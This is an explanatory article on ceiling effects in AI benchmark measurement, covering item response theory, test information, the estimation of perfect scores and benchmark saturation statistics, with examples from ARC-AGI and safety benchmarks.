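# Ceiling effects in measuring the latent traits of AI systems

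## What is a ceiling effect, and what is a latent trait?

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to distinguish among those who take it, so that test-takers of unequal ability get nearly equal scores close to the maximum. Suppose two language models, A and B, each get 99 problems right on an easy test of 100 arithmetic problems. On a harder test of 100 problems, A gets 73 right and B gets 27. Someone who saw only the easy test's results would think the models were equally good at arithmetic. A was already better when they took the easy test, but that test had almost no problems hard enough for A's advantage to affect the scores.

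A test, usually called a benchmark in AI research, is a set of tasks scored under fixed rules, and an item is one scored question or task in it. A latent trait is a property, such as mathematical ability or readiness to refuse harmful requests, that testers infer from responses because they cannot observe it directly. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) restricts "ability" to performance within a stated domain and under a stated procedure, and warns against reading it as general intelligence. Headroom is the range above a test-taker's present level in which the test can still register a difference. A and B have almost no headroom on the easy test. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where a test is so hard that unequal test-takers all score near zero.

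A ceiling therefore depends on who takes the test as well as on its questions. *The “New Psychometrics”*, a textbook chapter on the methods described below, gives the example of a logical reasoning test whose hardest item lies below the ability of 22 per cent of the people who took it. The test has a ceiling for those people, but it may work perfectly well for the other 78 per cent. The ceiling may not matter to a school that only wants to know who has mastered the basics.

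### True scores and traits

The older way of thinking about scores, classical test theory, splits the observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, which is the average a test-taker would reach over infinitely many independent sittings of the same test, and E is random error. This is useful if the concern is luck, since it gives a way to estimate how much a score would vary on a second sitting.

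The main problem near a ceiling is compression of the true score T, rather than luck. Suppose A's true score on the easy test is 99.8 and B's is 98.2. Averaging a thousand runs would remove nearly all the error, but the gap between the two models would still be about 1.6 points. T also doesn't carry over to another test, because A has a different true score on the harder one. Classical theory offers no way to separate the properties of the test-taker from those of the test.

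Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that make the separation item by item. They calculate the probability of passing an item from the test-taker's position on the trait and the item's properties. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which applies IRT to language models, notes that accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, treats all items equally, whereas an IRT estimate of ability takes their difficulty into account. According to the textbook chapter, the trait in any such model must have no upper limit, because there could always be a more able test-taker or a harder item, and the probability of success must stay between 0 and 1. Together, these requirements imply a ceiling effect, because the trait can keep rising indefinitely while the score can only approach its maximum.

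### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses it for language models that mark short exam answers, and writes it in this form:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability that the test-taker passes the item. The test-taker's ability, θ (theta), is the estimated position on the latent trait, and b is the item's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with e about 2.718, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, and is one half when they are equal.

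Suppose a test-taker's ability θ is 1.5 and an item's difficulty b is 0.5. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is 0.368, and 1/(1 + 0.368) is 0.731, so the test-taker passes items of this difficulty about 73 per cent of the time.

The unit of this scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. In the example, the odds are 0.731 to 0.269, or 2.718 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.718 is 1, which is the difference between ability and difficulty. Each further logit of ability multiplies the odds by 2.718. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore set the zero by convention, often at the average difficulty of the items or the average ability of the test-takers.

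The Rasch model allows items to differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination (a) is how sharply the chance of passing rises around the item's difficulty. When a = 2, a test-taker one logit above that difficulty passes 88 per cent of the time and a test-taker one logit below it passes 12 per cent of the time, so the item tells them apart well. When a = 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent, and one would need many such items to be confident of the difference. Setting a to 1 for every item gives the Rasch model. A negative value is a warning sign because it means more capable systems do worse on the item.

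Both models let the probability range from 0 to 1, but real items do not always span that range. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, start from a three-parameter model with a guessing term for the chance that a very weak system is right by luck, as on multiple-choice questions. With that term at zero, it becomes the two-parameter model. An upper asymptote below 1 allows for items that even an arbitrarily able system may fail, for example because the answer key is wrong.

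Researchers disagree about which version to use. Under the Rasch model, test-takers who answer the same items and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, regardless of which items they got right. Defenders consider this a strength, while critics say it wastes information. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the Rasch model for language models because item difficulties then stay comparable across suitable groups of test-takers, apart from a constant shift, and this property weakens when discriminations vary. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses the two-parameter model. The choice makes little difference to the arithmetic of ceilings, and the Rasch model is easier to follow.

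### The arithmetic of the ceiling

On a test of 100 items, all of difficulty 0, raising a system's ability by half a logit multiplies its odds of success on each item by 1.65, wherever the system starts. The change in its expected score, however, depends on where it starts.

| Ability before and after | Expected score before | Expected score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50.0 | 62.2 | 12.2 |
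| 2 to 2.5 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 0.7 |

The same improvement in the trait raises the score by 12 items in the middle of the scale but by less than one item near the top. A developer whose system improved near the top might well report no improvement.

The two models from the beginning fit this pattern. Suppose A has ability 6, B has ability 4, and every item on the easy test has difficulty 0. Their expected scores are then 99.8 and 98.2. If the items are independent, A scores exactly 99 in about 19 per cent of sittings and B in about 30 per cent, and B matches or beats A in nearly one comparison out of four. On items of difficulty 5, A is one logit above the items and B one logit below, so their expected scores are 73 and 27.

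IRT does not remove the ceiling from scores already collected. When all items are equally difficult, the ability estimate is the logarithm of the number right over the number wrong, so A and B, with 99 right each, both get 4.6. The estimate is also less stable near the ceiling. Going from 50 right to 51 moves it by 0.04 logits, while going from 98 to 99 moves it by 0.70, and a perfect score has no finite estimate. Test information, the precision that a test gives at a stated ability, quantifies this weakness. IRT does put easy and hard items on the same scale, which makes it meaningful to ask how far above the easy items a system stands and which further items would answer that question.

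The same reasoning applies to dispositions. Suppose each item is a harmful request, a refusal counts as a pass, and an item's difficulty is how hard the request is to refuse. Two systems that each refuse 99 of 100 crude requests may differ in how often they refuse better-disguised ones. The assumption that more of the trait always means a better chance of passing needs more care here than with arithmetic. *The “New Psychometrics”* points out that agreement with an attitude statement tends to peak when the statement is close to the respondent's own position and to fall off on both sides, and that it is unclear which pattern suits personality items. Refusing plainly harmful requests looks more like the arithmetic case, but this needs checking.

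### From educational testing to AI

IRT was developed in educational and psychological testing, and its foundations include Frederic Lord's work of 1952 and Rasch's of 1960. Ceiling effects were familiar in that field. In one widely used data set, 1,000 candidates answered five items from an American law school admission test, and between 55 and 92 per cent of them got each item right. The estimated difficulties of all five items are below the average candidate's ability, and the items are best at ranking the weakest candidates.

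Researchers began applying item response theory to AI before the present generation of systems. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* appeared at a language-processing conference in 2016. Two years later, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo treated video games, including Atari 2600 titles, as the items and game-playing programs as the test-takers. In such a case, nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so the standard procedure starts with rough estimates of the abilities, such as the number of correct responses, uses them to estimate the item properties, re-estimates the abilities from those, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. The two researchers stress that the results are relative to the population of systems and problems, and that another population may give different values.

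Since 2025, the test-takers have mostly been large language models, and saturation has become one reason to use item response theory. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* searches for items that a given model passes about half the time, and adds harder ones when the existing item bank yields only saturated responses.

### Three states that look alike on a leaderboard

Nearly equal top scores on a leaderboard can have at least three causes. The test may have no items hard enough to measure further ability. Errors in the answer key may cap the score below 100 per cent, so that the leading systems already score as high as any system can. Or the systems may really have stopped improving. Saturation statistics alone do not distinguish these causes. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) classes a benchmark as saturated when the gap between its best and its median model is under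 5 per cent of the score range, and any of the three causes could produce such a gap. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) systematically studies how benchmarks become saturated.

ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and have been hard for AI systems, illustrates the distinction. *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the series, lists ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between June and November 2026 that all scored exactly 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version. On the newer ARC-AGI-2, the same entries range from 89.2 per cent, for Claude Fable 5 in June, to 95.8 per cent, for GPT-6.2 in November, so it is unlikely that the companies' systems had stopped improving.

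Errors in the answer key are harder to rule out, and three companies reaching the same score should raise that suspicion. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) provides some evidence against it. Two people tried the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them solved every task, which would be unlikely if some of the keys were wrong. But this evidence is indirect, because the foundation tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set. It would help to know whether all ten systems fail the same few tasks, which their percentage scores don't show.

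That leaves the lack of harder items, and the leaderboard seems to include a real pair like A and B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both score 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, they score 7.78 and 30.16 per cent. The case is less clean than the invented one, because GPT-5.6 is slightly ahead on ARC-AGI-2, by 92.5 per cent to 90.4. A single trait therefore doesn't seem to explain the two models' order on all three versions. This is less surprising given that ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of exploration and goal-setting, among other things, beyond what the earlier versions covered.

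Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of older moves. That 25-point gain is larger than the 22-point gap between GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. OpenAI was defending its own model's score, but ARC Prize found a comparable effect with the later GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent under the standard harness and 99.9 per cent under one that uses OpenAI's memory features.

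In the comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both score 93.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Fable 5.1 scores 87.8 per cent and Opus 5 scores 73.2 per cent. The science questions may have been too easy to separate the two models, or the models may be equally good at science while one is better at mathematics. Harder science questions would help decide between these explanations, preferably including some that both models still get wrong.

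Harder tests can also create a floor effect, where scores are too low to tell systems apart. Grok 4.5, Muse Spark Open and Mercury 3 Preview can still be compared on ARC-AGI-2, where they score between 52.6 and 61.8 per cent, but all three score below 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

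## How precisely does a test measure near the top of its scale?

Models A and B each got 99 of 100 easy problems right. Their ability estimates under item response theory were both 4.6, although A's true ability was 6 and B's was 4. Errors of this size are normal near a ceiling. If we know the properties of the problems, we can calculate how large the errors will be at each ability level before any system takes the test.

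### Item and test information

An item is useful for measuring a system if a small change in the system's ability would noticeably change its chance of passing. In the two-parameter model, where P = σ(a(θ − b)), the rate of change is

P′ = aP(1 − P)

This slope is steepest when P is one half and almost flat when the system nearly always passes. Luck matters too. The result of a single item is 1 or 0, with variance P(1 − P), and the more it varies by chance, the harder it is to see the effect of ability. Item information is the square of the slope divided by this variance:

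I(θ) = (P′)² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

When a = 1, an item that the system passes half the time carries 0.25 units of information. An item that it passes 99 per cent of the time carries 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much.

Test information is the sum of the information of all the items. The sum is valid if the items are independent, meaning that for a system of a given ability, passing one item doesn't change the chance of passing another. The standard error of ability is then

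SE(θ) = 1/√I(θ)

This is roughly the standard deviation of the estimates a system would get if it could take the same test many times. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) credits the formula to Lord's *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems* (1980).

*The Basics of Item Response Theory*, an introductory textbook, uses the example of a three-item test with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. A test-taker who passes only the first and third items gets an ability estimate of about 0.3. The test information at that point is 0.66, so the standard error is 1/√0.66, or 1.23 logits. The textbook calls this very imprecise, which is expected with only three items.

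An item's information at its own difficulty is proportional to the square of its discrimination, so an item with ten times the discrimination carries a hundred times the information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the responses of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Fitted discriminations are uncertain, however, when few systems have taken the items.

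However, a sharp item measures precisely only over a narrow range. When a system's ability equals the item's difficulty, an item with a = 2 provides four times as much information as an item with a = 1. When the system is three logits above that difficulty, the item with a = 2 provides 0.010 units and the item with a = 1 provides 0.045. A test made of sharp, easy items therefore loses precision sooner as systems improve.

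Which items are most informative depends on the system's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* illustrates this with HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, and a simulated training run in which ability rises from −7 to 7. Very easy items are most informative at the start of the run and very difficult ones at the end, so adaptive tests match each item to the current estimate of ability.

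### One hundred easy items

Suppose a test consists of 100 Rasch items, all of difficulty 0. Its information is 100P(1 − P), which gives the following values.

| Ability | Expected score | Test information | Standard error of ability (logits) | Standard error of score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 19.7 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 10.5 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
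| 3 | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 0.66 | 1.23 | 0.8 |

The error of the ability estimate is six times as large at ability 5 as at ability 0. At ability 5, the 100 easy items measure no more precisely than the textbook's three items do for a test-taker in the middle of those three items' range. Reducing the error at ability 5 to 0.20 would take about 3,760 items of difficulty 0, or 100 items of difficulty 5.

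Most real tests mix difficulties, so their precision declines more gradually. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, a set of course notes by Briggs, fits the two-parameter model to 1,500 students' answers to 31 mathematics items from a Colorado state test. Twenty-three of the items have difficulties below the average student's ability. Using the item values listed in the notes, the standard error works out at 0.34 for a student with an ability of −1 and 0.95 for a student with an ability of 3. The three hardest items supply a third of the information at an ability of 3.

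The standard error is an approximation that gets worse near the ceiling. On the test of 100 easy items, a system of ability 5 gets everything right in about half of its sittings, and a perfect score has no finite ability estimate. The standard error of 1.23 can't describe the spread of estimates when about half of them are infinite. It is best read as a sign that the test gives very little information about ability at this level.

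Even with one item wrong, a symmetrical margin of error is misleading. A and B's estimated ability of 4.6 has a standard error of 1.0, so the usual 95 per cent interval of about two standard errors on each side runs from 2.6 to 6.6. It is better to find the interval for the pass rate first and then convert its ends into logits. An exact binomial calculation for 99 correct answers out of 100 gives a pass rate between 94.6 and 99.97 per cent, or an ability between 2.9 and 8.3, which reaches much further above the estimate than below it. Lee and Harris describe earlier work in which converting the ends of an interval this way performed better than the usual normal approximation.

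### Why one error shrinks while the other grows

The last two columns of the table show that as ability rises from 0 to 5, the error of the score falls from 5.0 points to 0.8, but the error of the ability estimate rises from 0.20 logits to 1.23. Someone who looks only at percentage scores will mistakenly think that the test measures the best systems most precisely.

Scores become more stable near 100 because they have less room to vary. A system that passes 99.3 per cent of items will nearly always score 98, 99 or 100, but systems that are much better or somewhat worse will also get these scores. At ability 4, the curve rises by about 1.8 points per logit, so the score's error of 1.3 points corresponds to 0.75 logits, the figure in the table. At ability 0, the curve rises by 25 points per logit, so an error of 5.0 points corresponds to only 0.20 logits.

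The contradiction is most extreme at a perfect score. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage is the square root of P(1 − P)/n, where n is the number of items. Using the observed pass rate of 100 per cent for P gives an error of zero. Lee and Harris note that Lord's estimate of the error of a raw score is also zero at both ends of the scale. A leaderboard that uses such a formula would show a perfect score as 100 plus or minus 0.

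The test is worse at detecting small improvements near the top, even though its percentage scores look steadier there. An improvement of 0.1 logits is half as large as the standard error at ability 0, but only 0.13 times as large at ability 4. Both ratios hold whether one measures in points or in logits, because how well a test can distinguish two systems, which is usually what matters, barely depends on the scale. The growth of the error itself does depend on the scale. Lee and Harris say that this pattern is a direct consequence of the ability scale and reverses when one converts ability to raw scores, and that Lord himself saw no unique virtue in the ability scale.

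### A perfect score has no finite estimate

The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates ability as the value that makes the observed responses most probable. Under the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. For A and B, with 99 of 100 right, that was 4.6. A system with all 100 right has no finite estimate, because P would have to equal 1, and it is below 1 at every finite ability.

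The likelihood of a perfect score on this test is P to the power of 100, which is 0.51 at ability 5, 0.78 at 6, 0.97 at 8 and 0.995 at 10. It keeps rising with ability, so it has no maximum to use as the ability estimate. It also levels off, so the responses give almost no reason to prefer 10 to 8.

If a system passes every item, a higher ability always fits its responses slightly better, even when the items differ in difficulty. In the two-parameter model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to ability is the sum of a(u − P) over the items, where a is the item's discrimination, u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the modeled probability of a pass. When every u is 1, each term is a(1 − P), which is positive at every finite ability as long as the discriminations are positive.

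In Briggs's data, two of the 1,500 students got all 31 items right, and the software estimated their ability as infinite. According to *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, to avoid this, programs remove such test-takers from further analysis and print a row of asterisks instead of an estimate. Excluding two of 1,500 students would hardly matter, but excluding every perfect scorer from a comparison of AI systems could remove the systems people most want to know about.

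Another workaround is to replace the perfect score with one slightly below it. Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, treats 25 out of 25 as 24.7. The responses don't determine how much to subtract, but the choice affects the estimate. On 100 items of difficulty 0, treating a score of 100 as 99.7 gives an ability of 5.8, while treating it as 99.5 gives 5.3.

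### Adding a prior

A more principled answer is to add information from outside the test through a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each ability is before the system has answered anything. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each ability is after the test. For a perfect score, the likelihood levels off at high abilities while a bell-shaped prior keeps falling, so the posterior has a peak. The analyst can report either the ability at this peak, called the posterior mode, or the posterior mean.

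Both give finite estimates for every pattern of responses, and both pull those estimates towards the middle of the prior, most strongly where the test provides little information. In Briggs's data, leaving out the infinite estimates, the standard deviation of the students' estimated abilities was 1.16 with maximum likelihood and 0.92 with posterior means. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99, so the choice of method made little difference to most students' relative positions.

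The choice of prior makes a large difference for a perfect scorer. The table below shows the results for a score of 100 out of 100 on items of difficulty 0, under several normal priors with a mean of 0.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior mode | Posterior mean | Standard deviation of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

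The responses are identical in all three rows. Widening the prior from 1 to 3 raises the posterior mode by 1.8 logits, whereas one wrong answer lowers it by only 0.2 under the narrowest prior. The narrowest prior also gives the smallest posterior standard deviation, but most of that apparent precision comes from the prior.

This matters for AI evaluation because *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* takes the posterior mode as a language model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do the same, using a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That standard deviation is less arbitrary than it looks, because in fits like theirs it sets the unit of the ability scale and the items' discriminations adjust to match. The numbers in the table therefore don't transfer directly to their results.

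Using a prior still assumes that the system being scored resembles a random draw from the population the prior describes. This may be reasonable for another student in the same school year, but it is less reasonable for a new leading AI system, whose developer was trying to surpass all the earlier ones. If the prior comes from older and weaker systems, it will tend to pull the new system's estimate down, most strongly when the test is too easy to measure that system precisely.

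A prior doesn't help rank perfect scorers either. If two systems get every item right on the same test and the analyst uses the same prior for both, the systems' estimates will be the same.

### Warm's weighted likelihood

Thomas Warm proposed a different correction in 1989, building on work by Frederic Lord. In *Unbiased Estimators of Ability Parameters, and of Their Parallel-Forms Reliability* (1981), Lord studied the bias of maximum-likelihood estimates, meaning the difference between their long-run average and the true ability. The estimates are too extreme on average, so they tend to be too high for strong test-takers. On 100 Rasch items of difficulty 0, Lord's approximation gives a bias of 0.10 logits for a system of ability 3 and 0.27 logits for one of ability 4.

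Warm's method removes most of this bias by weighting the likelihood before maximizing it. In the Rasch and two-parameter models, the weight is the square root of the test information. Information falls towards zero for abilities far above the items' difficulty, so the weighted likelihood eventually falls too, even for a perfect score. The estimates are therefore finite when every response is correct, as Partchev confirms in *wle*, the manual page for a program that implements the method.

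When all the items have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, Warm's method amounts to adding half a pass and half a failure to the results. A system with 100 of 100 right gets an ability estimate of ln(100.5/0.5), or 5.3, with a standard error of about 1.4. A system with 99 right gets 4.2 instead of the uncorrected 4.6. The method requires no assumption about a population of systems, which is an advantage over an ordinary prior when nobody knows what population a new system belongs to.

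Linacre (2007), in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*, explains the method as using the mean of the likelihood instead of its peak. This description is helpful for ordinary scores, but it can't be literally true for a perfect score, because the likelihood then never falls as the trait level rises and so has no finite mean.

In a later article, published in 2009, Linacre tested how well the correction works. He took 25 Rasch items spaced 0.2 logits apart and calculated the average estimate at each true ability over all 33,554,432 possible patterns of right and wrong answers. The correction worked well for abilities between about −4 and 4 logits. The largest correction was only 0.23 logits, less than half the standard error, and the bias was below 0.1 logits within two logits of the centre of the test. Linacre concluded that the bias does not matter for most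 practical purposes.

That conclusion doesn't settle what to do with perfect scores. Linacre applied the correction to the maximum-likelihood estimate in a single step, which requires a finite estimate to start from, and he left his substitute for the perfect score uncorrected. The full method gives a perfect scorer a finite estimate, but it depends heavily on the length of the test. The same system would get 5.3 for a perfect score on 100 items and 7.6 for one on 1,000. The formulas also assume the item properties are already known. Lord warns that his are not adequate when abilities and item properties are estimated together from the same data, as often happens with AI benchmarks.

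### Reporting a lower bound

All of these methods produce a single number that the responses can't really support. An alternative is to report only what a perfect score rules out. A weak system is very unlikely to get everything right, so a perfect score is evidence against low abilities but not against high ones.

Let f be the probability that the system fails an item. It gets 100 independent items right with probability (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. To find the 95 per cent bound, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

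f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

On a 100-item test, a system that fails more than about 3 per cent of items would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives a quick approximation of this failure rate. If all the items have difficulty 0, the more exact rate of 0.0295 corresponds to an ability θ of ln(0.9705/0.0295), or about 3.5. After a perfect score, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that θ is above about 3.5.

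| Perfect score on | Failure rate below | Ability above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 25.9% | 1.1 |
| 100 items | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 items | 0.3% | 5.8 |

For long tests, each tenfold increase in length raises the lower bound on ability by about 2.3 logits, the natural logarithm of 10. Requiring more confidence lowers the bound. At 99 per cent confidence, a score of 100 out of 100 shows only that the failure rate is below 4.5 per cent and that ability is above 3.1 logits.

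The 95 per cent describes how often the method works. If a system's ability is below the bound, testers who use the method after every perfect score will wrongly conclude that it is above the bound in fewer than 5 per cent of the system's sittings. The 95 per cent is not the probability that a particular system's ability is above 3.5, which would require a prior.

A prior can be strong enough to pull the best estimate of ability below the lower bound. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior mode after 100 of 100 correct answers is 3.4, slightly below the bound of 3.5. After 1,000 of 1,000, the mode is 5.2 and the bound is 5.8. In both cases, a system with the estimated ability would rarely get a perfect score.

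### What the bound assumes

The conversion from a failure rate to an ability assumes that every item has difficulty 0. If the difficulties vary but are known, one can find the ability at which the probability of passing all the items is 0.05. Suppose 90 items have difficulty 0 and 10 have difficulty 3. A perfect score then puts the ability above 4.5, one logit higher than if all 100 items had difficulty 0. A test with only items of difficulty 0 would need about 272 of them to reach the same bound.

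The bound on the failure rate holds even if the items differ in difficulty, provided they are a random sample from a larger pool. Lee and Harris explain that Lord's binomial model treats a test as such a sample. The 3 per cent bound then applies to the average failure rate across that pool. It doesn't cover harder items left out of the pool, and a system could fail every item of one rare type while its overall failure rate stayed below 3 per cent.

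Independence is easy to violate. Suppose the 100 items are really 20 problems, each in five versions with different names or numbers, and a system that solves one version always solves the other four. The test then contains only 20 independent results. The bound on the failure rate rises to 13.9 per cent, and the bound on ability falls from 3.5 to 1.8. Running the same 100 items ten times also isn't equivalent to running 1,000 different items, because the repeats show how reliably the system passes those 100 but little about how it would do on new ones.

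The scoring must also be correct. A grader that mistakes half of all failures for passes would double the bound on the true failure rate to 5.9 per cent, which lowers the bound on ability to 2.8. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used string matching, which looks for particular words or phrases, to decide whether a model had refused the harmful requests in the AdvBench safety benchmark. This method could count a response as a refusal if it apologizes and then complies.

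If the answer key is wrong for even one item, a score of 100 is a reason for suspicion. The system must have given the same wrong answer as the key, either by making the same mistake or by having seen the key during training.

If these assumptions hold, a perfect score on the 100 easy items is good evidence that a system has passed an ability of 3, but it can't show whether the system has passed 5. It also can't show which of two perfect scorers is better, even when one took a longer test. If one system gets 100 of 100 right and another gets 1,000 of 1,000 right from the same pool, the lower bounds on their abilities are 3.5 and 5.8, but the first system may still be more able.

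## How can one tell that a test or an item has reached its ceiling?

A perfect score is an obvious sign that a test has reached its ceiling, but a test can stop separating the best systems well before any of them gets everything right. Some signs of this appear in the total scores, and others only in a table of which system passed which item. The table is usually more useful because it also shows which part of the test no longer separates the systems.

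### The share of top scores

Researchers who develop health questionnaires often say that a ceiling effect is present if more than 15 per cent of respondents get the highest possible score, as in *The development and validation of the hospital organizational environment scale*. Papers that use this rule cite earlier work for the figure instead of deriving it, and it is best treated as a convention. If the trait is normally distributed and 15 per cent of people score the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish between people more than about one standard deviation above the average, a point with no special significance.

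One problem with applying the rule to AI is that the share of models with perfect scores depends on which other models took the test. If four of the 20 models on a leaderboard have perfect scores, the share is 20 per cent and the test has reached its ceiling under the rule. Adding 20 older, weaker models lowers the share to 10 per cent, so the test no longer counts as having reached its ceiling, even though it still cannot distinguish between the four leaders.

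The leaders may also bunch together below the maximum. Ten leaderboard entries all scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, which would not count as a ceiling under a rule that counts only perfect scores. A looser rule that includes scores near the maximum handles this better. *Advancing Balance Assessment in Stroke Rehabilitation* counts patients who score in the top tenth of the scale's range, and finds more than 20 per cent of all patients there on most of the conventional balance tests.

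The rule also doesn't work for single right-or-wrong items. *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items* applies it to each question in a survey of trainee teachers. All 22 questions about their satisfaction with the teaching exceed the threshold, with about half the respondents choosing the top answer. The flag may be a fair warning for a question with several graded answers. But on a right-or-wrong item a pass is the highest possible score, so the rule would flag every item that more than 15 per cent of systems pass, including those that half of them pass, which are often the most informative.

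### The shape of the score distribution

*A Survey of Actual Test-Score Distributions With Respect to Skewness and Kurtosis* (Lord, 1954) covered 48 aptitude and achievement tests. Scores on the easier tests tended to be negatively skewed, with most people bunched towards the top and a long tail of low scores. Some researchers therefore use negative skew as a sign of a ceiling.

Ho and Yu (2015), in *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, argue that skew is neither necessary nor sufficient for a ceiling effect. They define a ceiling effect as too little precision to distinguish high scorers as finely as one wants, so whether a test has a ceiling depends partly on its purpose. Skewed scores can still be precise. If we squeeze the upper half of a precise scale, the scores become negatively skewed, but every pair of test-takers stays in the same order and the test distinguishes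 them as well as before.

The opposite case is more common in Ho and Yu's data, 504 score distributions from American state school tests in 2010 and 2011. All 174 distributions of raw scores were negatively skewed. The other 330 used scores that the states had converted with item response theory, and these were typically close to symmetrical. The conversion moves the top few scores further apart, which happens to balance the crowding there, but it adds no information about the best students. Ho and Yu picked six of the most symmetrical distributions as illustrations, and all six had very few distinct scores at the upper end.

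One sign of a ceiling is a small number of different scores among the top 10 per cent of test-takers. If scores followed a normal curve over evenly spaced points, about 29 per cent of the points would fall in that range, or 14 points on a test with 50. The median for the Texas tests was two. On some tests in Texas and New York, more than 10 per cent of students had the top score, so a school couldn't have used those tests to select the best 5 per cent.

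Their other statistic is the gap between the highest score and the next one. In eight states this gap could exceed one standard deviation of the students' scores, and in three states it could exceed two, so a single question could greatly change a student's result. The gap is also large on the earlier test of 100 easy items, where the last correct answer raises the score by 1.1 logits even with Warm's correction.

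Skewness is even less useful for AI leaderboards, which often list only a few dozen systems and don't sample them from a definite population. Counting distinct scores still works, because ten entries sharing the same score is a bad sign however the other scores are distributed.

### Overlap among the leaders

Leaders with different scores may still be too close to call. Suppose one system scores 95 per cent and another 93 per cent on a test of 1,000 items. If they had taken separate random samples of items, the standard error of the difference would be

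√((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07)/1,000) = 0.0106

or about 1.06 percentage points. The gap of 2 points is 1.88 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96.

But the two systems took the same items, so it is better to compare them item by item. The first system fails 50 items and the second fails 70. Suppose 40 of these failures are on the same items. Then the first system alone passes 30 items, and the second alone passes 10. If the systems were equally able, each of these 40 items would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the test has separated the two systems quite convincingly.

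Now suppose the two systems have only four failures in common, so that the first alone passes 66 items and the second alone passes 46. A split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time between equal systems, so the evidence of a difference is much weaker. The percentage scores are the same in both cases, so publishing only percentages leaves out the information needed to tell whether the leaders really differ.

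### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. A new test is needed when the leading models all score 99 per cent, but not when they all score 30 per cent, because a better model could still score well above them.

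To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

index = exp(−R²)

Here, m is an effective number of items, by default the square root of the actual number, n. The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the error. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and a value of 0.9 or more counts as very high. Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of these scored at least 0.9.

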